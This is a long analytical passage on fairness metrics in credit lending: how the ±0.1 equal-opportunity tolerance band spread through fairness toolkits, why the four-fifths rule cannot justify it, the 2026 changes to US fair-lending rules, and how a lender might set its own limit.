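In the draft law paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A model's accuracy measures only how well it predicts the variable its designers chose, which is usually a stand-in for something else. If the stand-in is biased, a fairness constraint may lower measured accuracy while improving decisions by the standard that matters.

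Loan data may count a borrower as having defaulted for being 90 days late on any account, even if they repay the loan in question. If a lender records defaults more readily for one group, a model can score well by predicting who will be treated worse. Changing the model's decisions would then lower its measured accuracy without making it any worse at finding people who repay.

A lender should ask how a reported loss of accuracy was measured, because accuracy depends on the record of outcomes, which may be biased. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) depends on the same record, so the lender should correct any bias in it before adjusting the cutoffs.

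Cofone also argues that some fairness criteria cannot conflict with accuracy because they are defined by it. Equal opportunity, for instance, requires a model to be equally good at finding qualified people in each group. This argument is less convincing, because a model can meet that requirement while finding fewer qualified people overall. At its cheapest target, the example lender approves 100 fewer qualified people in total than it does now.

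The cost can also be real when the outcome is exactly what the lender cares about. If a default loses $1,500, lending to the 60 additional protected applicants who default loses $90,000, however we define accuracy. Cofone's argument does show that the size of the cost depends on the outcome, the available data and the model. A lender that hasn't tried to improve those can't know how much of the cost is unavoidable.

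### What US law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. If the example lender uses cutoffs of 560 and 600 for two racial groups, applicants with 590 points get different answers because of their race. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and a refused applicant could challenge it even if the lender meant to help qualified people. Fu and colleagues say existing law prohibits using protected characteristics in both predictions and cutoffs.

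ECOA makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which lenders can set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Lenders had more freedom to select participants by race or sex before April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which puts ECOA into effect. The new rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in these programs, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* and a law firm's summary, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programs (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026).

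The same rule removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group. Under the old regulation, a lender could be liable for such a practice without intending to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. No US law required equal TPRs, but a lender with a large gap in approvals had a legal reason to look for a better model.

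The change followed Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The CFPB proposed its rule that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule without substantive changes on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

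The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the official text of the rule, bases its main argument on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of an action. The CFPB finds no such wording in ECOA, and the Court has never decided whether the Act allows these claims. The agency also worries that the threat of liability discourages innovation and leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies.

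Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report on ECOA, which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, adds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the phrase "on the basis of" did not stop the Supreme Court from recognizing disparate impact in employment. The historical evidence for the old rule is strong, but it may not be enough for a court that puts most weight on the statute's text.

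Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. In the first, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule stays in force while the case proceeds. The law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the CFPB's view may well prevail. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

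Disparate impact still matters for many lenders. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other home-related loans, and a 2015 Supreme Court decision allows disparate-impact claims under it, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on them. State law may allow similar claims for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. Borrowers can also still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of it.

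Cutoffs based on neighbourhood income, like those the Philadelphia Fed tested, are harder to classify. Neighbourhood income isn't a protected characteristic under ECOA, but the revised commentary on Regulation B prohibits neutral criteria that stand in for one if the lender designed or applied them to favour or disfavour people on that basis. A lender that lowered its cutoff in poorer areas to reach more low-income borrowers would have a better defence than one whose records showed that it chose those areas for their racial make-up.

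### Narrowing the gap without using group membership

A lender can often reduce its TPR gap with a model that doesn't use an applicant's group as an input. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but on different people, so one may wrongly reject fewer qualified applicants from a protected group. Researchers call the existence of many almost equally good models "model multiplicity". Cofone cites work on it as evidence that making a model fairer often reduces its accuracy less than people assume.

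To take advantage of this, a lender trains many models with different variables, settings or ways of handling missing records. It leaves group membership out of the inputs but uses it, or an estimate of it, to compare the models' results. Suppose the example lender's most profitable model earns $2.16 million with an EOD of −0.08, and another earns $2.15 million with an EOD of −0.04. Choosing the second model costs the lender $10,000 in profit, less than the $17,500 it would cost to reach the same EOD with separate cutoffs. The second model also treats applicants with the same information alike.

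Such a model may not exist, and a long search can find one that only looks better. With 500 qualified applicants in the protected group and 3,000 in the unprotected group, the lender's measured EOD has a standard error of about 0.02. If 50 models all had a true EOD of −0.08 and their errors were independent, the best would appear to have an EOD of about −0.03. Models tested on the same applicants tend to share errors, so the apparent improvement would usually be smaller. The lender should still check its chosen model on applicants it didn't use in the search.

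The lender can also change how the model learns. It can reweight or resample its training data, or penalize the model during training for a gap in TPRs. Either way, the lender needs group membership only for training. But a model trained to close the gap may use a proxy for group membership, such as the type of shop where people use their cards. It would then favour unprotected applicants who shop there, but not protected applicants who don't.

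The 2026 rule makes the legal position of these methods less certain. They apply the same standards to all applicants, but the lender considers race when it chooses or trains the model, a practice the CFPB says disparate-impact liability wrongly encouraged. Some commenters on the rule asked whether lenders could lawfully use statistical techniques such as proxy analysis to check their own compliance. A lender probably has a stronger legal position if it can show that its chosen model predicts repayment about as well as the alternatives.

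Collecting better information about applicants carries less legal risk. A lender could invite everyone who scores just below its cutoff, regardless of group, to submit rent payments or bank records. If qualified protected applicants score low because information is missing, this would help them most, and it would also help unprotected applicants in the same position. Hardt and colleagues recommend separate cutoffs only when a lender can no longer improve its data or its model.

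## Where the band of plus or minus 0.1 comes from

With an EOD of −0.08, the example lender could keep its current cutoffs under a tolerance band of ±0.1 but not under one of ±0.05. Fairness software and research papers often use the wider band.

One chain of citations for the ±0.1 band leads back to a demonstration website that IBM built for AIF360, but IBM's paper about the site doesn't explain the number. The four-fifths rule in US employment law is an unlikely source, because it measures something else and would only occasionally give a limit of 0.1.

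### IBM's demonstration website

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the toolkit. The paper gives 0 as the ideal value for the EOD, the AOD and the difference in approval rates, and 1 for the ratio of approval rates. It also describes a website where people could try the toolkit without programming.

In early mock-ups of the site, visitors had to choose a dataset, one or two protected characteristics and one metric from a list of up to five. This overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, so the designers asked visitors only to pick one of three datasets and then showed them all five metrics. The designers also changed the charts after learning from user feedback that it was important to show a colour-coded range of values that count as fair or biased.

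The range was therefore meant to make a chart easier to read. The text of the paper and its appendices doesn't give the limits as numbers or explain how they were chosen.

The band appears in a later paper, *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2022), which compares models trained on real and artificial patient records. Three of its five authors worked at IBM Research. They count a model as fair if its EOD is between −0.1 and 0.1, and use the same range for the AOD. For both ranges, they cite IBM's demonstration, which they date to 2018 and last visited in March 2022. The band was probably on the site by March 2022, but the citation doesn't establish whether it was there from the start or whether IBM was the first to use it.

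IBM's other teaching materials are less definite. AIF 360's *Medical Expenditure Tutorial* calculates the EOD and the AOD for a model that predicts who will need a lot of medical care, but gives no target more specific than "close to 0" for either. It sets a numerical limit only for the ratio of favourable predictions between groups, which should typically be within 0.2 of 1.

Mahoney and colleagues advise organizations to define their own acceptable thresholds for bias and accuracy. In their worked example from census data, the share of people with a high income is 10.5 percentage points lower among non-White people than among White people. An algorithm adjusts the data and reduces the gap to 5.1 points. They call this very effective because the gap has more than halved, and don't mention that it now also falls within the band of plus or minus 0.1.

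### How the band spread

Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, used AIF360 to test 12 ways of reducing bias in credit models. Moldovan applies the band to the EOD, the AOD and the difference in approval rates, but explains it only for the AOD, saying that the interval was chosen "for practical reasons".

The band may have affected one of the study's findings. Moldovan expected from earlier research that no method could satisfy every fairness criterion at once, yet three methods passed all five of the study's fairness tests on a set of 21,568 Romanian consumer loans. This result is less surprising because the conflicts between criteria are sharpest when each requires exact equality, and these tests allowed gaps of up to ten percentage points. The study also didn't test calibration, one of the criteria in the best-known conflict.

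Bhanot and colleagues extended the band to a third metric, the larger of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps. They cite no source for this limit, which they set at 0.1 to match the other two. One of their models predicted which patients would die within 30 days, so that doctors could direct care to them. It is not obvious why the acceptable gap in finding those patients should be the same as the acceptable gap in approving loans.

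The band also appears in other software. An example notebook from TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit, applies it to differences in approval rates, and the documentation for the FairLib library describes it as generally acceptable. Holistic AI's *Metrics* lists −0.1 to 0.1 as the "fair area" for the EOD and for more than ten other measures, some of which have different units.

Three of those measures compare approval rates. Statistical parity is the plain difference. Cohen's D divides the difference by the standard deviation of individual decisions, which is about 0.47 for the example lender. The 2SD rule also expresses the difference in standard deviations, normally those of the gap that chance alone would produce. With 1,000 applicants in one group and 4,000 in the other, that standard deviation is about 0.017. The same limit of 0.1 therefore allows very different gaps:

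| Measure | Largest approval gap that a limit of 0.1 allows the example lender |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 10 percentage points |
| Cohen's D | About 4.7 percentage points |
| 2SD rule | About 0.17 percentage points |

Holistic AI's table gives a limit of ±0.1 for the 2SD rule, but the rule is named for a limit of two standard deviations, which is 20 times as large. The table also gives ±0.1 for the difference between two groups' average scores, which would be a tenth of a point on a credit score that runs from 300 to 850. For one measure of recommendation systems, the "fair area" runs from zero to infinity, which includes every value the measure can take. Probably nobody considered each of these limits separately, so the table is poor evidence that 0.1 is right for the EOD.

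Some toolkits leave the choice of threshold to the user. MathWorks' *Explore Fairness Metrics for Credit Scoring Model* shows how to calculate several metrics and tells users to determine the thresholds for their own situation. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, looked at seven toolkits and found that only Fairlearn didn't suggest a threshold. The other six suggested 80% for the ratio of approval rates, a threshold taken from employment law.

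### The four-fifths rule

The rule is in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. It covers hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. If the selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will usually treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hires 50% of the men who apply, the threshold for women is 40%.

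Watkins and Chen traced the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% figure, but they quote an account of the drafters' meeting that describes two compromises. Some drafters wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff had no practical way to carry one out. Some people also wanted a threshold of 70% while others wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%.

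A rough test was useful to the federal agencies because they had far more cases than they could investigate thoroughly. In 1978 the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year. In their published answers to questions about the Guidelines, the agencies explain that the rule of thumb "is not intended as a legal definition" and is meant to keep their attention on serious discrepancies.

The rule has never had much authority in court. According to Watkins and Chen, failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. In one recent case, a federal court decided that an employer could not defeat a claim just by complying with the rule. Even with strong statistical evidence, the person suing must also link the disparity to a particular practice, and the employer can then argue that the practice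 is necessary for its business.

The four-fifths rule doesn't cover lending either. Watkins and Chen point out that Regulations B and C, which implement US fair-lending law, don't mention it in this context. A lender that approves protected applicants at 85% of the highest group's rate can't rely on the rule for protection, and a lender at 75% hasn't broken it.

Its future in employment is now doubtful. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and put pressure on employers to consider race. Civil rights advocates fear the opinion will make workplace discrimination harder to prove, according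 to Hill (2026) in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Other agencies could still apply the Guidelines. The change would have limited effect on Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, because the EEOC can make binding regulations under it only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

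### How software turned the rule into a test of fairness

Watkins and Chen trace the "disparate impact" metric in fairness software to a definition that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. It divides the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes by the majority group's and reports disparate impact if the result is 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen compare this with the Guidelines step by step and identify several changes:

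- The Guidelines describe what federal agencies will generally treat as evidence. In the metric, a low ratio is disparate impact by definition.
- The Guidelines apply to employment decisions, while the metric applies to any decision with a favourable outcome.
- The Guidelines compare every racial or ethnic group with the most successful one, while the metric reduces them to two groups.
- The metric uses the majority as its reference group, even if another group has a higher rate.

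The last change can reverse a result. Suppose an employer hires 50% of applicants from the majority group and 70% from a smaller group. Under the Guidelines, the majority's rate is 71% of the highest rate, so the rule flags the disparity. The metric divides 70 by 50 and gets 1.4, which is above 0.8, so it doesn't flag the disparity.

Some toolkits deal with this by adding an upper limit of 1.25, which is 1 divided by 0.8. Moldovan does the same. Holistic AI instead uses 1.2, so the result can depend on which group's rate is the numerator. With approval rates of 41% and 50%, the ratio is either 0.82, which passes, or 1.22, which fails.

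Some software also applies the 80% threshold to other metrics. Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 for several measures, including the FPR. The stated reason is the 80% rule. The software company H2O.ai, however, acknowledges in a paper that the threshold may not be relevant to measures other than the ratio of selection rates.

Watkins and Chen mainly worry that people will mistake a calculation for a legal analysis, and they recommend that researchers stop calling the metric "disparate impact". That seems right, particularly for products sold to lenders. FairPlay's Mortgage Fairness Monitor, for example, sorts results into below 80%, 80% to 90% and above 90%, although the four-fifths rule isn't part of fair-lending law. But an organization could still reasonably use the 80% threshold to choose which decisions to look at first, as the agencies did, so long as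 it didn't treat a pass as proof of fairness or legality.

### Why the four-fifths rule cannot justify 0.1

It is tempting to see the ±0.1 band as a version of the four-fifths rule for differences, especially when a table lists the two together. None of the sources above derives one from the other, and the arithmetic doesn't work in general. The rule allows a gap of one-fifth of the highest rate, so the size of the gap depends on that rate:

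| Highest group's rate | Lowest rate that passes four-fifths | Gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.675 | 0.54 | 0.135 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The two limits agree only when the highest rate is 0.50. If the example lender applied the four-fifths rule to its TPRs, an EOD as low as −0.16 would be acceptable, because the unprotected group's rate is 0.80.

More fundamentally, the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which include people who would default. The example lender approves 46% of protected applicants and 67.5% of unprotected ones. The ratio is 0.68, which fails the rule, but the lender's EOD of −0.08 is inside the band. Suppose the lender instead approved 300 of the 500 qualified protected applicants and 375 of the 500 who would default. It would then approve 67.5% of both groups and pass the rule with a ratio of 1, but its EOD would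 be −0.20, outside the band.

Both results are correct. Selection rates and TPRs measure different things, so we can't use even a well-justified threshold for one to decide what gap to accept in the other.

### Reasons for having a band

There are better arguments for allowing some gap, although most of them don't lead to 0.1.

One reason to allow a band around zero is that exactly equal true-positive rates are almost impossible in a sample, especially a small one. A lender with thousands of qualified applicants in each group can get much closer to equality, so the band should narrow as the number of applicants grows. A fixed limit of 0.1 would be far wider than a large lender needs.

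A small gap may also be unimportant or too expensive to remove. With separate cutoffs, closing the second half of the example lender's gap cost nearly twice as much as closing the first. The lender could reasonably stop before zero, but where to stop is a judgment that depends on its costs and on what a refused loan means to the applicant. At an EOD of −0.1, 50 of this lender's 500 qualified protected applicants would go without loans they would have received at the other group's approval rate.

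*EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of how stakeholders choose fairness metrics, recorded their reasons for the thresholds they chose. Some wanted no difference between groups, while others thought this unattainable and accepted a small margin. Stakeholders also mentioned the trade-off with accuracy, legal limits, and the balance of gains and losses. Some would have changed the threshold according to the protected characteristic, or loosened it when a model took more factors into account. Reasoning like this would produce different bands for different decisions.

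A monitoring system also needs a threshold for investigation, because a bank that checks hundreds of models every month can't investigate every nonzero EOD. The federal agencies had the same problem in 1978, and a rough threshold let them start with the most serious discrepancies. But the threshold should depend on how many alerts the staff can investigate and how much harm a missed problem could do. A bank with three models can use a much narrower band than one with 300.

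The best argument for 0.1 in particular is that other people already use it. A shared limit makes it harder for a lender to choose a band after seeing its result, such as deciding that 0.15 is acceptable when its EOD is −0.12. It also lets a buyer or regulator sort many systems quickly.

This is an advantage, but a band of 0.05 would have it too if everyone used it. Sources also apply the convention differently. For instance, Holistic AI counts a gap of exactly 0.1 as fair, while Moldovan does not. And if lenders published both groups' TPRs, readers could compare them without a band.

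### What users do with a default

There is little direct evidence of how practitioners use these thresholds. Watkins and Chen counted more than 600,000 downloads of fairness toolkits by February 2022 and considered this a reason to worry about misuse. But about 58% of the downloads were of Fairlearn, the one toolkit that didn't suggest a threshold, which makes the total less alarming. Download counts also don't measure how many people followed a toolkit's advice.

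Watkins and Chen found one case in which a data scientist using Fairlearn looked for a suggested threshold, couldn't find one, and took the 80% threshold from AIF360 instead. One person's choice doesn't prove much, but it fits with what the designers of IBM's website learned from their users, who needed help to tell which values were acceptable. Leaving out a default may therefore not be enough to make people choose their own threshold. Without guidance on how to choose, they may borrow a number that someone else chose for a different purpose.

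## Objections to a fixed band, and how to set one for a given decision

The ±0.1 band spread largely because one source copied another, but that alone doesn't make it a bad limit. More serious objections apply to any fixed limit used for every kind of decision. Each has at least a partial reply, and a lender can use the replies to choose a limit that suits its own loans.

### The same difference at different rates

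Suppose a cautious lender approves 18% of qualified unprotected applicants and 10% of qualified protected ones. Its EOD is −0.08, the same as the example lender's, but a qualified protected applicant is only slightly more than half as likely to get a loan as a qualified unprotected one. If a generous lender approves 99% and 90%, its EOD is −0.09 and its TPRs look similar, but it wrongly refuses qualified protected applicants ten times as often as qualified unprotected ones.

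| Lender | Protected TPR | Unprotected TPR | EOD | Ratio of TPRs | Ratio of FNRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious lender | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Example lender | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Generous lender | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 10 |

All three are inside the band. So is a lender that approves 9% of qualified unprotected applicants and no qualified protected applicants at all.

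Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue that researchers should usually compare rates by their ratio. They define the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger one, which gives

ratio gap = difference ÷ larger rate

No rate is above 1, so the ratio gap is always at least as large as the difference. A lender that keeps its ratio gap within 0.1 also keeps the difference within 0.1. But a lender can keep the difference within 0.1 and still have a much larger ratio gap. The cautious lender has a difference of 0.08 and a ratio gap in TPRs of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

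Yeh and colleagues tested how far the difference and the ratio gap can diverge by randomly generating 1.5 million simple prediction models for each of several settings. They used the COMPAS data on reoffending and LIAR, a dataset of political statements labelled by whether they were lies. The two measures nearly always agreed when comparing the groups' overall accuracy, because accuracy stayed between 0.3 and 0.7. They often disagreed when comparing false-positive and false-negative rates, which ranged from 0 to 1. Removing group membership and its proxies from the data kept the differences in these rates fairly small, but the ratio gap could still be anything from 0 to 1. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference even if nobody has tried to make it fair.

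Nobody would use most of these random models, so the experiment shows what is possible but not what is common. Yeh and colleagues also trained models under a fairness limit. With one training method, it made little difference which measure they limited. Another method is meant to guarantee that the limit holds on new data. When they used it to limit the difference in FNRs on the COMPAS data, the ratios of the FNRs still varied widely between models.

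The researchers also asked five teams why they had used differences in their papers, and all five said they had followed earlier papers. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, and they advise anyone who uses differences to report ratios as well.

But using a ratio also requires choosing between TPRs and FNRs, because their ratios differ. Yeh and colleagues measure equal opportunity with FNRs, which gives the example lender a ratio gap of 0.29 (0.08/0.28). With TPRs, the gap is 0.10. The cautious lender has the worst ratio of TPRs in the table and the best ratio of FNRs. The difference avoids this problem because the gap in FNRs is always the gap in TPRs with the sign reversed.

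A difference is also easier than a ratio to convert into a number of people, and it is less misleading when both rates are tiny. FNRs of 0.002 and 0.001 have a ratio of 2, although the lender wrongly refuses only one more person per thousand qualified applicants in one group than in the other. A sensible compromise is to limit the difference and also check the ratio for whichever rate is smaller, the TPR or the FNR. For lenders that approve most qualified applicants, this is usually the FNR. If both TPRs are between 0.70 and 0.90 and differ by 0.08, the lower TPR is 9% to 10% below the higher one, but the lower FNR is 27% to 44% below the higher one.

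### A small gap with large consequences

The EOD counts decisions but does not measure what they are worth to anyone. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) shows that a tolerance for small gaps in probabilities can therefore allow a large gap in welfare.

They assign a value to each outcome and compare the groups' averages. In the simpler version of their model, let R be the value of getting a loan and repaying it, D the value of getting one and defaulting, and N the value of being without one. The protected group's disadvantage is the other group's average minus its own:

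disadvantage = (R − D) × gap in the share approved and repaying + (D − N) × gap in the share approved

Each gap is a share of all applicants in the unprotected group minus the corresponding share in the protected group. Fadina and Schmidt prove that if the groups' outcomes differ at all, you can make the disadvantage as large as you like by your choice of values. They choose values that leave only one term in the sum, then make the stake in that term large enough. For example, if the gap in the share of applicants who are approved and repay is 0.001, a stake of 100 million produces an average disadvantage of 100,000.

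This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof puts no limit on the stakes. Fadina and Schmidt next show that if no stake is larger than K and no gap is larger than ε, the disadvantage can't exceed 3εK. So when stakes are limited, as they are in lending, a small enough gap guarantees a small disadvantage. But K is much larger for a mortgage than for a small personal loan, so the same ε can't be right for both.

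Their credit example is a mortgage of 210,000 on a house that costs 300,000, with the borrower's savings covering the other 90,000. They estimate that after ten years a borrower who repays is 310,000 better off and one who defaults and has to sell is 160,000 better off. Someone who was refused and rented instead has 190,000. The lender approves 80% of each group. Among those it approves, 95% of the unprotected group and 90% of the protected group repay, so 76% and 72% of all applicants get a mortgage and repay it. The disadvantage is

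150,000 × (0.76 − 0.72) − 30,000 × (0.80 − 0.80) = 6,000 per applicant

The approval rates are identical and the other gap is only four percentage points, but the average loss is substantial.

Fadina and Schmidt mistakenly conclude that the lender could remove the disadvantage by cutting the protected group's approval rate to 60%. In their calculation, 72% of the group still get a mortgage and repay it, which is impossible if only 60% get one. Even if the lender could refuse every future defaulter and nobody else, the protected group would still be 3,600 behind. If 90% of those approved continued to repay, the lender would have to raise the approval rate to about 86% to remove the disadvantage. In practice, more than 10% of the extra borrowers would probably default.

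Even a very tight limit on the EOD might not reveal this disadvantage, because the disadvantage comes from defaults. Fadina and Schmidt give a similar example in which a college admits 80% of each group, but only 70% of the protected group's students finish, compared with 90% of the other group's. If a successful outcome is worth 170,000 and the alternatives are worth nothing, the protected group's average disadvantage is 27,200. Admitting everyone in that group would still leave a disadvantage of 3,400, so the college would have to help more of its students finish.

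For wrongful refusals, the average loss per qualified protected applicant is the size of the gap multiplied by what a loan is worth to someone who repays it. Suppose a loan from the example lender saves a qualified borrower $3,000 compared with the next-best option. An EOD of −0.08 then costs qualified protected applicants an average of $240 each, although 40 of them lose $3,000 and the rest lose nothing. In the mortgage example, a loan is worth 120,000 more to a repayer than renting, so the same EOD would cost an average of 9,600. The EOD would have to be −0.002 to keep that average down to 240.

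### When the limit becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose a lender has TPRs of 0.68 and 0.80 and needs to bring its EOD from −0.12 to −0.10. With the example lender's applicant numbers, it could approve 10 more qualified protected applicants, refuse 60 more qualified unprotected applicants, which helps nobody, or choose a definition of default that narrows the gap. The EOD doesn't show which it did. Once inside the band, the lender gets no recognition for narrowing the gap further.

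*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that fairness measures are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Each measure is a simple stand-in for a complex moral idea, such as an equal share of benefits and burdens. An algorithm that has to satisfy the measure while keeping its predictions as accurate as possible has no information about that idea. One result is "levelling down", in which the groups become equal because the better-off group does worse.

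Levelling down is harder to defend in lending than in hiring. If an employer with ten interview slots passes over a good candidate from one group, somebody else gets the slot. In Weerts and colleagues' lending example, the number of loans isn't fixed, so refusing a qualified unprotected applicant doesn't free up a loan for anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) also treats levelling down as a case of Goodhart's law, and attributes the problem more to how people enforce equality measures than to the measures themselves. It extends the warning to using these measures to choose which model to deploy.

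As one defence, *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) recommends keeping the test data away from the people who train the model and telling them only the scores, or only whether the model passed. This prevents a team from adjusting a model until it does well on a particular set of applicants. It doesn't prevent levelling down, which would lower the gap on any data. To detect that, an auditor can compare each group's TPR with its previous value and question any improvement in the EOD that comes from a fall in the higher TPR.

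It also helps not to promise too much to lenders whose EOD falls inside the band. Hardt and colleagues and *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) both treat fairness criteria as ways to find problems, not as proof of fairness. A lender that can't advertise a passing EOD as proof of fairness has less to gain from manipulating the EOD, but also less to gain from honestly improving it.

### Should both directions count the same?

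Under a band of −0.1 to 0.1, EODs of +0.08 and −0.08 are equally acceptable. Some researchers care about only one direction. Fadina and Schmidt do not count a gap in the protected group's favour as a disadvantage. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, have the auditor name the harmful direction in advance and leave the other direction to a separate test.

The case for a one-sided limit is that auditors usually check a group because lenders have excluded it in the past, and another gap would add to that exclusion. A wrongful refusal may also do more damage in that group because, as Weerts and colleagues point out, it is worse for someone who generally has a harder time getting a loan.

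But with a one-sided limit, a lender could have an EOD of +0.50 and pass. Corrections can overshoot, as demographic parity did in Hardt and colleagues' test on credit scores, and qualified unprotected applicants, of whom there may be many, also deserve fair treatment. At an EOD of +0.08, the example lender would deny loans to 240 qualified unprotected applicants who would have received them at the protected group's rate, compared with the 40 protected applicants affected now.

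A better solution is to limit the gap in both directions but choose each limit separately. Suppose the lender finds that 70% of the qualified protected applicants it refuses do not get a similar loan elsewhere, compared with 40% of the unprotected ones. A gap of 0.04 against the protected group would then do as much harm per qualified applicant as a gap of 0.07 against the unprotected group. Without evidence like this, equal limits are easier to justify. A US lender should also take legal advice before setting unequal limits by race, because ECOA protects applicants of every race.

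### Rules that don't name a limit

Regulators rarely settle the question for lenders, and Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) explain why in *Fair-Enough AI*. Official documents call for accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without saying which should give way when they conflict, an omission Bambauer and Zarsky call "abdication". Officials then criticize companies for falling short on one of these goals, without asking whether fixing that problem would have made another worse.

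The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) told developers to test for disparities but gave no minimum thresholds. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, the EU's 144-page AI Act sets no minimum requirements and doesn't prioritize among its obligations.

The Blueprint's first example of a discriminatory algorithm is a company's system that charged more to refinance a student loan if the applicant had attended a historically Black university. The study behind the claim compared three invented applicants who differed only in whether they had attended Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask two questions that the Blueprint doesn't answer. The first is whether the system would still count as biased if it gave Howard graduates the same rates as graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly White university whose students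 have similar qualifications and career prospects. The second is whether it matters if Black borrowers default less often than White borrowers on the same terms.

None of these rules endorses ±0.1. A lender might adopt it to fill this gap because it is a definite number, but could still face criticism while inside the band. Unless the law sets a priority, Bambauer and Zarsky would instead accept almost any careful, deliberate trade-off as "fair enough", provided the system isn't needlessly bad in any respect. They also recommend that developers document and justify their choices.

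A tolerance backed by written reasons is easier to defend than one borrowed from elsewhere. The weakness of this standard is that the developer both chooses the limit and has to meet it. Bambauer and Zarsky worry that vague official frameworks will become box-ticking exercises, and a developer's own explanations could too. Those explanations are more convincing if they include figures that outsiders can check and the views of people who might be refused.

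Those people may want a tighter limit. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. For each characteristic that concerned them, such as age or gender, participants chose a fairness measure and the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. Most limits were below 6%, while the researchers describe 10% or 20% as usual among experts. Some participants first wanted perfect fairness, then accepted a small departure for practical reasons. They tolerated less unfairness where they expected more harm.

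The study suggests that a lender shouldn't assume its applicants would accept a limit of 0.1. It doesn't show that 0.06 is the right limit for the EOD, because the participants applied their percentages to several different measures, some of which concern individuals instead of groups, and choosing a stricter limit had no downside for them.

### Setting a limit for the example lender

The example lender can start by converting each possible limit into a number of people, which requires only the number of qualified protected applicants (500). The table also gives the ratio of FNRs, assuming the unprotected group's TPR stays at 0.80.

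| EOD | Qualified protected applicants refused who would have loans at the other group's rate | Ratio of FNRs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 10 | 1.1 |
| −0.04 | 20 | 1.2 |
| −0.05 | 25 | 1.25 |
| −0.08 (now) | 40 | 1.4 |
| −0.10 | 50 | 1.5 |

At an EOD of −0.10, a bank with 50,000 qualified protected applicants would refuse 5,000 more of them than if it approved them at the other group's rate. Each applicant faces the same added chance of wrongful refusal at a smaller lender with the same EOD, but the bank has more reason to spend money on reducing it because more people are affected.

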